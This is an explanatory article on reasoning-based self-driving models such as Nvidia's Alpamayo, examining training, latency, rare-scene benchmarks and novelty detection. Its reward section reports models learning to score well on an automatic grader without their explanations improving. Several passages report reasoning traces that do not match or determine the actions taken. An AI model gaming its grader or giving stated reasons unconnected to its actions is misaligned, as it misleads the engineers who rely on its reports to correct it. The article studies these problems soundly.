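A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) that brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a bend with a 500-metre radius slows to 13.7 metres a second in a tenth of a second and turns by about 0.16°. Planning in terms of acceleration and curvature stops the network from drawing a path that jumps sideways.

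To train the action expert, Nvidia mixes the human driver's recorded controls, u, with random noise, ε:

u_t = t·u + (1 − t)·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the driver's controls. The network learns to predict u − ε, the direction from the noise to those controls. In use, it starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in ten small steps. Different noise can lead to different paths, such as passing the van or waiting behind it, which suits situations with more than one safe action.

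Nvidia prevents this training from altering the backbone. The backbone learns about driving separately, by predicting the driver's controls as a sequence of tokens that the car never uses. The action expert's training therefore can't correct a backbone that has misunderstood the scene, as 雷峰网's *英伟达博客发声* points out about a later model with the same arrangement.

The models also use only very recent images. Alpamayo 1 gets images from the last 0.4 seconds, and the newest small model gets at most two seconds of images. If a lorry has hidden a police officer for longer than that, the officer isn't in the images, so another system in the car has to store the officer's instruction.

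### Writing down the reasons

Recorded driving shows what a driver did but not why, so somebody has to supply the reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier collections of driving explanations for vague advice to be careful and for irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some explanations cited events that happened after the decision, because the annotators had watched the whole clip.

Nvidia tries to avoid this in its "Chain of Causation" labels by splitting each clip, usually half a second before the driver changes what the car is doing. Annotators first watch only the two seconds before the split and mark anything that could affect the decision, such as the stopped van. Then they watch the six seconds after it and pick the driver's first decision from a fixed list of seven options for speed and eight for steering. Finally, they write a short explanation using only the causes they have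 already marked.

Nvidia considers it essential for people to check about a tenth of the labels, and uses large models such as GPT-5 to produce the rest. It also used GPT-5 to grade labels, after finding that the model's judgements agreed with human ones 92% of the time. In this grading, the structured labels scored more than twice as high on cause and effect as free-form explanations.

Even for a good label, the annotator has to infer why the driver acted, because the driver never told anyone. For example, a driver may slow down for a man at the kerb because they heard the man's friend call to him, while the annotator writes that the driver slowed for a parked car.

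The automatic method can also miss moments when the right decision is to keep doing the same thing, because it looks for changes in the car's motion. For example, if a driver stays stopped after an officer disappears from view, the method would probably skip that moment, even though it is the most useful one for training.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

A model that has learned reasoning traces and paths by imitation can still plan a path that doesn't match its trace. In one of Nvidia's examples, the model correctly wrote in its trace that the car should stop and then drive on, but it planned a path in which the car stopped halfway and never started again.

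Nvidia therefore adds a round of reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same scene, each with a trace and a path, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The score combines three rewards:

- A large reasoning model compares the trace with the label and grades it from 0 to 5.
- A rule-based check gives 1 if the trace and the path agree on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
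- A path scores better if it stays close to the human driver's, avoids collisions and doesn't jerk the car about.

Nvidia tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of Alpamayo 1, with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Trace grade | Trace and path agree | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + trace reward | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
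| + trace and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| + trace, agreement and safety rewards | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning trace improved the explanations, but they matched the driving less often. Adding the agreement reward fixed the mismatch, but it can't establish that the trace determines the path, because a model that worked out the path from the images and then wrote a matching sentence would get the same reward.

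The grader can also be a weak point. 雷峰网 describes an experiment on a later model, Alpamayo 2 Super, in which a baseline reward raised the automatic score by 13.4% but human ratings by only 1.8%. With AlpaJudge, a grader that Nvidia calibrated against human judgement, the automatic score rose by 10.2% and human ratings by 11.4%. So a model can learn to score well without its explanations improving much, unless the developer keeps checking the grader against human judgement.

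### Two routes to the steering

These models get most of their non-driving knowledge from the backbone's earlier training on general text, images and video. They also get some from the labels, because the large models that write them were trained on far more than driving logs.

Suppose an officer is holding up a hand at a green light. The backbone might write in its trace that the car should stop because an officer is halting traffic, and the action expert would then plan a stop from those words. But the backbone's image features may already distinguish an officer halting traffic from a pedestrian waving, so the action expert could plan the same stop directly from those features, regardless of what the trace contained. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes the first case as generating an action through the trace and the second as generating it alongside the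 trace. Alpamayo's design allows both.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much the reasoning trace affects the planned path in four VLAs. They edited each model's own trace without changing the images and measured how far the path moved, then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured the effect of blanking the cameras.

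In Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo 1, rewriting the reasoning trace to give a different decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, about five times as much. Deleting the trace had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. This suggests that the trace can influence the path when it contradicts the images, but usually adds little to the model's internal features.

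Alpamayo 1 was less sensitive than Alpamayo 1.5 to all three kinds of edit that changed the trace's meaning. The released version of Alpamayo 1 was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the agreement reward may have strengthened the link between reasoning and action in Alpamayo 1.5. But Nvidia's overview also lists a newer backbone for Alpamayo 1.5, which could explain some or all of the difference.

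Manalu and colleagues also found that when Alpamayo 1.5's trace stated left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. Some of the mismatches may not be real errors, because a car that moves slightly left in its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was heading. For AutoVLA, a model from another group, the trace and path matched in 187 of 202 scenes. But on the same set of scenes, rewriting AutoVLA's decision moved its path only about 8% as much as blanking the cameras did, so its traces and paths probably agree because they come from the same features.

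*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link. When Alpamayo 1.5 was given traces that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, it produced nearly identical paths as long as it also had images or motion history. The two studies differ on whether the trace has a small effect or no measurable effect, but in both the images had far more influence.

A car may drive just as well if its knowledge reaches its actions without passing through the reasoning trace. But the difference is important to an engineer who reads the trace to find out why a car hit something, because fixing the stated reason may leave the real cause in place. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that faster models may keep the performance gains from training on traces but lose the link between the trace and the action.

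One way to strengthen the written approach is to make the text an instruction. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate models. The high-level model reasons about the scene and writes a detailed command, such as to accelerate and make a wide left turn while watching the junction. The low-level model plans the path from the camera image and that command, without receiving the reasoning. An engineer can therefore read everything that passes between the models, although the low-level model could still plan from the image alone.

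### The cost of thinking time

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres per second. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that its model took 99 milliseconds to get from images to a path on a workstation graphics card, in which time the car would travel 1.4 metres. Generating a 40-token reasoning trace took 70 of those milliseconds. Without the trace, the same process took 29 milliseconds.

A trace of 40 tokens is about two sentences. Generating 1,000 tokens at the same rate would take 1.75 seconds, during which the car would travel 24 metres. That is further than the 14 metres it needs to stop once it brakes hard.

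Larger models make this worse, because generating each token uses nearly all of the backbone's parameters. Nvidia's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes a model with about 34 billion parameters, trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million reasoning traces. The model needed 72 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor, and Nvidia intends it to run in the cloud.

Distillation can bring some of a large model's ability into a car. The large model, or teacher, processes recorded scenes in advance, so it doesn't have to respond in real time, and a small student model learns from the results. Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests training the student to match either the teacher's outputs or internal features.

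Nvidia released such a student, Alpamayo 2 Edge, in November 2026. Its backbone has about 2.45 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in Alpamayo 2 Super, which wrote the traces used to train the smaller model. According to the summary in Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), the delay from camera to path is 160 to 190 milliseconds on Nvidia's in-car computer. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres in that time. The delay is longer than the 100 milliseconds that *Alpamayo-R1* gives as the usual requirement for real-time driving, though it would be quick for a human driver.

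Distillation partly brings back the coverage problem. The student learns what the teacher did in the recorded scenes, so if no clip contained a loose mattress, the student may not learn what the teacher could have inferred about one. The student's backbone also had general training, but a model a thirteenth of the size probably retains less of it.

Alpamayo 2 Edge also saves time by skipping the trace in ordinary driving. It outputs a marker that the situation is routine, and the action expert plans the path as usual. According to 雷峰网, Nvidia has disclosed no separate risk detector, so the model has to learn when to write a trace. Skipping it works on an empty road, but the model may also skip it when reasoning is needed, for example if it doesn't understand that a flapping mattress on the car ahead is dangerous.

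### Fast systems, slow systems and arbiters

Another approach is to run a fast system alongside a slower one that reasons. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* describes a design in which a fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to locate objects and describe the road. A slower, Gemini-trained vision-language model interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. Both feed a shared decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead. Even if there is room to pass it, the vision-language model can signal that the car should go another way.

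Knowledge from the vision-language model thus reaches the decoder without requiring a full written explanation. Waymo also uses its large models as teachers for the smaller ones that run in its cars, so its approach is more similar to Nvidia's than their different components suggest.

A slow system's advice has to stay true long enough to be useful. After two seconds, "the van's driver is unloading" will probably still be true, but "the man is about to step out" may not be. SteerVLA avoids this problem because its low-level model waits for a new command from the high-level model at every step, but the low-level model therefore can't react faster than the high-level model can write commands.

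Nvidia's in-car design uses both a conventional planner and a reasoning planner, according to a talk by Matt Cragun, a product director at Nvidia, summarised in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). Each planner proposes a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. If the reasoning model hallucinates a clear road, the car can still follow the conventional planner's path.

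Choosing between the two planners is hard when they interpret a scene differently. Suppose the conventional planner finds room to pass a rolling roadblock, and the reasoning planner stays behind it. Both paths avoid a collision, so an arbiter that checks only distances and comfort might pick the faster one. An arbiter that always favours the conventional planner would ignore the reasoning planner in the very cases it was added to handle. Always picking the more cautious path would work here, but it would keep the car stopped when an officer is waving it through a red light.

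### What runs on the road

Turing, a Japanese company, uses a single end-to-end model. Its chief technology officer said at the same conference that the company was adding a way to anticipate people hidden in blind spots. He also wanted language as a layer between the model and people, so that the car could talk with them and explain its decisions.

Momenta, which supplies driving software to carmakers, emphasizes language less. It is moving to a world model called R7, which is supposed to learn physical common sense and cause and effect from large amounts of real driving. Driving data alone might teach the model how a van brakes or a bicycle wobbles, but it seems less likely to teach it what an officer's unfamiliar gesture means.

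These systems are at very different stages:

| System | Known use |
|---|---|
| Waymo's fast encoder and vision-language model | Part of the system behind its public robotaxi service |
| Alpamayo 1 | City driving in a test vehicle |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Teaching, labelling and evaluation in the cloud |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | Available for developers to build into cars |
| SteerVLA | Driving in a simulator |
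| Turing's end-to-end model | Tests in a minivan, including in Tokyo traffic and on snow |

Waymo is the only one of these developers known to carry the public in driverless cars with a vision-language model in the system. It doesn't seem to have published how often that model changes what a car does, or what the car would have done without it.

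## Do reasoning models handle rare situations better?

Most driving models that write out their reasoning do better on rare scenes than models that don't, but the written reasoning may not be the cause. The evidence comes from recordings and simulators, and nobody seems to have published an on-road comparison of the same car with and without reasoning.

### Choosing the rare scenes

Three public datasets focus on rare driving, and each defines "rare" differently. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) has 4,021 clips, about 12 hours, of situations with a frequency below 0.03%. Motional's nuReasoning is less strict, since its 105 hours are about 1% of the driving Motional searched. Kannan lists four kinds of scene that qualified: unexpected behaviour by pedestrians and cyclists, unexpected behaviour by vehicles, difficult conditions such as bad weather or roadworks, and objects that are hard to classify.

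Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) recorded a thousand nine-second scenarios in south-west Germany over two years for the KITScenes LongTail dataset, described in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They chose road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather, and used an older dataset, nuScenes, to decide what else was unusual. About 88% of nuScenes is daytime driving and its top speed is around 60 km/h, so night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h both count as long-tail, though neither is rare on real roads. A high score on KITScenes therefore partly shows that a model copes with conditions that are scarce or absent in nuScenes, and a developer could fix the shortage of night driving by recording at night.

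Even situations at Waymo's threshold of 0.03%, or about one in 3,300, are much more common than the cases that worry Koopman. They are about as common as the rarer scenario type on which Zheng and colleagues improved performance just by adding examples. Some of Waymo's clips may show far rarer situations, because 0.03% is only an upper limit.

All three datasets are recordings, so they suit open-loop tests. Suppose roadworks block half the lane, and the recorded driver waited for an oncoming lorry before steering round them. A plan to go first might have been just as safe, but its distance from the recorded path would count as error. Waymo addresses this with a rater feedback score, based on human raters' preferences among possible paths. The score allows for more than one good action, but it can't show whether the car would recover from its own mistakes or how the lorry driver would react.

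### The KITScenes results

Wagner and colleagues score each plan from 0 to 10 by comparing it with several reference paths:

- 10 for driving like the human expert
- 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed
- 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction
- 1 for leaving the road without crashing
- 0 for crashing

Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points. Partial matches score less, so a plan that is 75% similar to the wrong-speed path gets 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A plan that resembles none of the references usually gets 3.5.

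In a check against closed-loop simulator results for one model, the new score had a correlation of 0.59, compared with −0.45 for ordinary distance error (negative because a larger error is worse). The new score is better, but it accounts for only about 35% of the variation in those results (the square of the correlation), compared with about 20% for distance error.

They tested ten reasoning models on the 400 test scenarios, without training any of them on the dataset first:

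| Model | Score | All stated actions executed | Score when a simple controller executes the stated actions | Score with reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 4.69 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 4.55 | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 33% | 4.31 | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 4.10 | |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 4.42 | 3.85 |
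| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 4.01 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 30% | 3.89 | |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 3.49 | |

Three driving models without reasoning scored 3.52 (DMAD), 3.29 (UniAD) and 2.74 (Epona). Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. The best ones do, but AutoVLA, a driving model that reasons, did worse than DMAD and UniAD.

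Alpamayo 2 had a higher average score than Alpamayo 1.5, OneVL, DMAD and UniAD, but all five had a median of 3.5, the default for a path that matches none of the references. Alpamayo 2's higher average came from scenes where it did not receive this default score.

The general-purpose models Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat all three non-reasoning models, even though neither was specially trained for driving and each received only one front-camera image, the car's past path and an instruction. This suggests that knowledge from outside driving helps, and the case for general reasoning depends most on that kind of transfer. But these models also reasoned before answering, so the result doesn't separate the effect of writing the reasoning down from the effect of broader knowledge.

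### Stated and executed actions

Wagner and colleagues extracted four actions from each reasoning trace, one each for speed and steering in the first three seconds and in the last two. They then checked whether the planned path matched them. All four matched in 3% to 50% of scenarios, depending on the model. The mismatch persisted when the general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

Requiring all four actions to match is strict. If each action matched 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would match in 41% of scenarios. On average, the models executed between 50% and 77% of their stated actions. The Alpamayo models usually write one sentence about one decision, so some of their mismatches may come from what the sentence leaves out.

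When the trace and the path disagreed, the trace was usually the better guide. Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of vehicle motion to turn the stated actions, such as "decelerate" and "steer slightly left", into new paths. Eight of the ten models did better with these paths than with their own, and Molmo2-ER improved the most. Wagner and colleagues describe the problem as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder", meaning that the models work out what to do but fail to turn it into a path.

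The simple controller's tuning could also explain the improvement. The researchers tuned it to match expert driving in the dataset's 500 training scenarios, whereas the models had no such tuning. A well-tuned controller might improve a weak model's path even if the model's stated actions were mediocre. Running the same controller with "keep speed, go straight" in every scene would show how much of the gain comes from tuning. The gains for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash were also only about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

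Both Alpamayo models performed worse when the controller followed their stated actions. Short commands leave out detail, and even the human expert's actions scored only 5.93 when reduced to such commands. For a model that already plans well, the lost detail may outweigh any benefit from following the reasoning trace.

Removing the reasoning altogether made little difference to the models' scores. Wagner and colleagues hid the reasoning trace from the part of the Alpamayo models that plans the path, and stopped AutoVLA and OneVL from generating their reasoning. No score changed by more than about 0.16, and three of the four rose slightly. The Alpamayo models also still planned mostly sensible paths when the researchers made the traces nonsensical.

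Manalu and colleagues found that editing a model's reasoning traces changed the path much less than blanking the cameras did. They also digitally removed the object given in a trace as the reason for the car's action, such as a stopped lorry, and ran the model again. The object consistently disappeared from the new traces, so the traces depended on the images, but the path didn't always follow the new trace.

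### What else could explain the higher scores?

Alpamayo 2 differs from DMAD in much more than its reasoning traces. Nvidia says the large version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has a backbone of 32 billion parameters, went through reinforcement learning after its main training, and uses cameras covering every direction. Its predecessor, Alpamayo 1, was trained on 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, including parts of Europe. Developers usually train UniAD and similar models on nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston and Singapore. German roadworks may therefore have resembled Alpamayo's training data more than DMAD's.

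To separate these causes, a developer could train six versions of one model on the same clips with the same computing power. Three would start from a backbone with broad general training and three from one without it. Within each group, one version would train without reasoning traces, one would train on traces but not write them while driving, and one would train on traces and write them while driving. The developer would test all six in closed loop on kinds of rare scenes that are missing from the clips. If the second version in each group drove as well as the third, the traces would be useful as training material but unnecessary in the car.

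*Alpamayo-R1* includes part of this comparison. Nvidia trained copies of one half-billion-parameter base model on the same clips with different labels. On difficult scenes, the copy that learned only paths had an error of 0.994 metres over six seconds. Adding short action labels, such as "slow down", reduced the error to 0.928 metres. Full reasoning traces reduced it to 0.868 metres, about 12% better than paths alone and about twice the improvement from short labels. However, these errors are for the best of six proposed paths, and a car has to choose one.

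Nvidia also ran a closed-loop test on 75 difficult 20-second scenes. With reasoning, the share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%, or from about 13 scenes to 8. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene. The average distance between incidents that were the car's fault barely changed, from 0.86 km to 0.87 km. Nvidia chose these scenes for dense interactions between road users, but the other traffic followed its recorded paths whatever the car did. The test therefore couldn't measure any benefit from predicting how other road users would respond to the car.

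This is fairly good evidence that training on reasoning traces improves a model. It doesn't show that the car has to write traces as it drives, because the better model both trained on traces and wrote them. The KITScenes results for later Alpamayo models suggest that writing them while driving adds little.

*More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) found a smaller benefit even in training. The researchers generated reasoning traces for nuPlan, a general collection of recorded driving, and trained models with different inputs removed. Removing the traces changed the planning scores only slightly, whereas removing the car's own motion and its navigation instructions lowered them sharply. In ordinary driving, a car's current speed is a good predictor of its speed three seconds later, so a model can score well using little other information. Reasoning can help more in rare scenes, which may be why Nvidia's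 gain was larger on the difficult ones.

### A small model without reasoning

In November 2026, a model that generates no reasoning text outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, Nvidia's closed-loop simulator. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes the model, which uses only cameras and has 68 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1.5. KE:SAI trained it in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1.

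KE:SAI credits a training method that prevents shortcuts. A model that receives the car's speed tends to keep that speed instead of reacting to the scene, and a model that receives points along its route tends to steer toward them even when they lie off the road. KE:SAI therefore taught its model to interpret images first, then added the speed, and added the route points last. It left out all the route points in 75% of the final training examples.

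The result shows that a model can drive well in AlpaSim without reasoning traces, a huge backbone or tens of thousands of hours of data. But AlpaSim mostly doesn't test rare situations. Its public suite has 913 reconstructed scenes, and *Argus* (2026) notes that published results on the simulator's main challenge track use 441 validation scenes of about 20 seconds each. There seems to be no published count of how many are rare. If the 441 scenes were a random sample of driving, and 0.03% of driving scenes were rare, they would include 0.13 rare scenes on average.

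*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) selected 100 harder scenes from the suite, based on how fast the recorded car was going and how much it had to turn. But difficult scenes aren't necessarily rare. These criteria would include a sharp bend taken at speed but might miss a police officer waving cars through a red light.

KE:SAI's model also had an advantage because about seven hours of its training data came from AlpaSim's own training scenes. It would be easy to test the model on KITScenes, and a score close to Alpamayo 2's would make the case for reasoning models in rare situations much weaker.

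### Switching the language on and off

The most direct closed-loop evidence comes from *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that can either write a short text before planning or plan directly. The model drove repeatedly in both modes along 220 simulated routes covering 44 kinds of scenario. Writing the text clearly helped on 14.5% of the routes (about 32), clearly hurt on 23.6% (about 52), and had no clear effect on the rest.

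The model completed 66.9% of the routes successfully when it wrote text at nearly every step, and 69.6% when it never wrote any. Ling and colleagues then trained a small switch to predict at each moment whether text would help. The switch turned text on about a fifth of the time, and the success rate rose to 76.2%. So text can help if the model uses it selectively.

A switch that turned reasoning on in complicated scenes, judged by the weather, the traffic and the number of events on a route, reached only 71.4%, about the same as turning it on at random half the time. It should have done better if reasoning helps because some situations are complicated. A switch trained for one model also worked less well in another. Whether reasoning in text helps seems to depend at least as much on the quirks of the model as on the situation.

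Ling and colleagues also tested unfamiliar situations, using a benchmark called Fail2Drive that includes animals crossing and completely blocked roads. These are the success rates for some of the systems they list:

| System | Standard scenarios | Unfamiliar scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| SimLingo with the switch | 84.0% | 59.0% |
| BevAD, trained without language | 83.3% | 68.7% |
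| PlanT 2.0, a learned planner given the simulator's own data | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D, an unlearned planner given the simulator's own data | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The switch helped SimLingo in unfamiliar scenes, but BevAD, which doesn't use language, did better. BevAD has six cameras and SimLingo has one, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

PlanT 2.0's result is more revealing because the simulator supplies information about its surroundings, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images. Its success rate still fell to 58%, and poor vision can't be the main reason. This supports Wagner and colleagues' view that deciding what to do in rare scenes is now a bigger obstacle than seeing them. But the system that decided best used programmed rules. Its name suggests that somebody adapted it to this benchmark. If so, its result shows that rules work well for rare situations that the programmer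 knows about.

### Better explanations and two-part models

SteerVLA has the largest reported closed-loop gain on scenes labelled as long-tail. It uses one model to reason and write a command, and another to carry it out. Gao and colleagues measured a driving score that combines route progress with penalties for violations and collisions. SteerVLA scored 90.71 on all 220 routes, 4.77 points more than SimLingo. Its lead was 8.04 points on 11 scenarios that the researchers classed as long-tail, including accidents and blocked junctions.

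In the paper's breakdown, reasoning accounts for only part of the overall gain. Splitting the system into two models, while keeping SimLingo's original labels, raised the score from 85.94 to 88.81, which is about 60% of the gain. The split also roughly doubled the system's size, since each model has its own billion-parameter backbone. Adding reasoning traces and more detailed commands raised the score to 90.71, and the remaining 40% is the combined effect of the two.

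The 11 scenarios also come from the standard simulator set, and SteerVLA learned from SimLingo's training data, which comes from the same simulator. These scenarios are probably closer to the training data than the ones in Fail2Drive. An accident blocking the lane may be rare on real roads but appear many times in a simulated training set.

In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the explanations themselves. In each of 416,119 frames from WOD-E2E, they marked up to five things that should affect the driver's decision. For each one, they recorded its position in the image, what it is likely to do and what it means for the car. A model trained on these annotations learns to locate something in the image, such as a cone, before reasoning about it.

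On average across eight models trained this way, path error over five seconds fell by 7.84, apparently in metres, and the rater feedback score for individual frames rose by 1.66. The reasoning traces also became 18.5 tokens shorter on average, which saved about a third of a second per frame.

However, the average error reduction of 7.84 metres is more than twice Alpamayo 1.5's error on KITScenes, which was 3.30 metres. Much of the reduction must therefore come from models that could hardly plan a path before training. To show that reasoning helped, one would have to compare these models with copies trained on the same frames and paths but without explanations.

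### New ways to fail

A reasoning model can describe things that aren't in the scene. Bao and colleagues warn that when explanations aren't linked to particular parts of the image, a model may rely on what usually appears in such sentences. For example, a reasoning trace about a crossing might mention a waiting pedestrian because the two often appear together. In Manalu and colleagues' experiment, the traces stopped mentioning objects that had been removed, which is reassuring, but the experiment didn't test for other invented details.

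Traces also leave things out. In one of Nvidia's examples, an early version of Alpamayo 1 approached a construction site, and its trace described following a red car in smooth traffic, with no obstacles to react to. After reinforcement learning, the trace included the barriers and the need to move right.

A model's explanation can sound plausible and mention only things that are really in the scene, yet still be wrong about causes. *CausalDriveBench* uses 7,285 questions to test whether models can tell which things in a scene affect the car. At a green light, for example, the car proceeds because of the light, a pedestrian beside the crossing would matter if she stepped out, and a parked van may not matter at all. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below the roughly 46% expected from guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly didn't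 plan more accurate paths.

Training a model to drive can also damage the general knowledge that developers chose it for. *CausalDriveBench* compared driving models with general-purpose models built on the same backbones, and the driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower. The size of the loss depended on how developers trained the driving models, so it may be largely avoidable.

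If the car's path hardly depends on the trace, a pedestrian invented in the trace may do little harm to the driving. Wagner and colleagues argue that traces are more useful for checking a model than people assume, because they often describe a better action than the one the model takes. Such traces are useful as advice, but they don't explain why a car crashed.

Writing also takes time. SimLingo took an average of 1.40 seconds per step in Ling and colleagues' tests, which the switch reduced to 0.55 seconds. SteerVLA took 2.51 seconds, although Gao and colleagues hadn't tried to make it fast. At 50 km/h, a car travels 19 metres in 1.40 seconds and 35 metres in 2.51 seconds.

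SteerVLA's driving score doesn't account for the time the model spends reasoning. Gao and colleagues' simulator required 20 decisions per simulated second, so the simulated traffic must have stood still while the model reasoned. Some developers have made reasoning much faster, as Nvidia did with Alpamayo 1. For slower models, a fairer test would keep the traffic moving, and Nvidia says AlpaSim can add artificial delays. A model that reasoned correctly about a falling mattress would then get credit only if it decided in time to respond.

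## What can a car do when it does not understand the situation?

The argument for general reasoning holds only if avoiding a difficult situation, stopping or calling for help would not make a car safe enough. If those responses would be enough, a car can handle a flapping mattress or a disco ball without understanding it, as long as the car notices that something is unfamiliar and then does something safe.

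A car must first recognize that a situation is unfamiliar, or it will neither stop nor ask for help. In the New York Times article carried by The Star, Koopman said self-driving technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation" and is then "prone to overconfidence and spectacularly stupid failure".

In May 2026, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée entered a closed freeway lane, swerved through the cones and accelerated to freeway speed. It wove past a truck and workers while police officers sounded their sirens and shouted at it to stop. Slade pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway. We don't know how confident the software was, but an unsure car should have slowed down.

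### Three ways to detect novelty

The cheapest method uses the confidence of a network that the car already runs. A classifier gives each possible answer a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(class i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

A network that has learned only "dry road" and "wet road" must divide 100% of the probability between them. On a frozen road, it might give "dry" a score of 6 and "wet" a score of 1. The probability of "dry" is then e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or 99.3%, although the road is neither. Low confidence is a better sign of an ambiguous scene, such as a damp road, than of an unfamiliar one.

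A second method trains several networks, called an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting points and measures how much they disagree. The networks tend to agree where the data had many examples and can differ where it had none. Five networks might put the chance that the frozen road is dry at 99%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%, but all put the damp road near 50%. Their disagreement distinguishes the unfamiliar frozen road from the ambiguous damp one. However, five networks take about five times the computation of one, and because they learned from the same recordings, they may all classify the ice as dry.

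The third method measures how far a scene is from the training data. It uses features, the numbers that a network computes from an image, and often a formula called the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the scene's features, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how they vary together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. D will be large for ice only if the features record what makes ice different, and a network trained to tell wet from dry may have discarded that information. D may also be small for a road worker's hand on a stop-sign pole, because every part of the scene is familiar.

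Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) compared these methods in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark of road photographs that contain animals, strange vehicles and other objects missing from the usual training data. They set each detector to catch 95% of the pixels belonging to unfamiliar objects, then measured how many ordinary pixels it wrongly flagged:

| Method | Ordinary pixels wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
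| Confidence of one network | 72% |
| Distance from the training data | 87% |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 91% |
| Network trained to be unsure about stand-in objects | 15% |

The last method did much better because its developers had trained it on everyday photographs as stand-ins for unknown objects. Later methods have brought the figure below 10%. But a detector trained this way also has a coverage problem, because it may work less well on objects that don't resemble the stand-ins.

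### One alarm in a hundred

Suppose a far better detector catches 99% of novel scenes and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Suppose also that one scene in 10,000 is novel. In a million scenes, 100 are novel, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary scenes. So 99 of its 10,098 alarms are correct, or about one in 100.

Engineers searching old recordings can sort through false alarms later, but a car has to respond to each one as it comes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a car that checks one scene a second will get a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, or 12 in a 20-minute ride. For half of its alarms to be right, that rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

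An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if the response does little harm. Easing off slightly is worthwhile whenever the harm it prevents in a novel scene is more than about 100 times the harm of a needless slowdown. Stopping in a traffic lane is much more harmful, so it requires much better evidence. A well-designed car would ease off at the first alarm, and stop or ask for help only if the alarm continued. But a continued alarm adds limited evidence, because a shadow that triggered a false alarm once will probably trigger another a second later.

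Even a perfect warning system wouldn't help a car that detects a danger and then responds wrongly. The car in San Antonio, for example, had detected the flood water before it drove in.

### Avoid, stop or ask

A company can keep its cars away from situations they handle badly by narrowing the operational design domain. Waymo did this when it tightened its weather limits after the flood and restricted freeway driving after its cars entered construction zones. Staff decide in advance where and when the car may drive, so it doesn't have to detect anything unusual. But this only works for dangers the staff can anticipate, and they couldn't have anticipated the man who lit a firework.

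A car already in difficulty is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, the safest stable state available when it cannot go on, such as a stop at the roadside. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 system must do this by itself, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, has pushed for four years to set a minimum standard for this condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3.

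Stopping can be dangerous in fast traffic, on a railway crossing or in rising water. It can also endanger people far from the car. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo.

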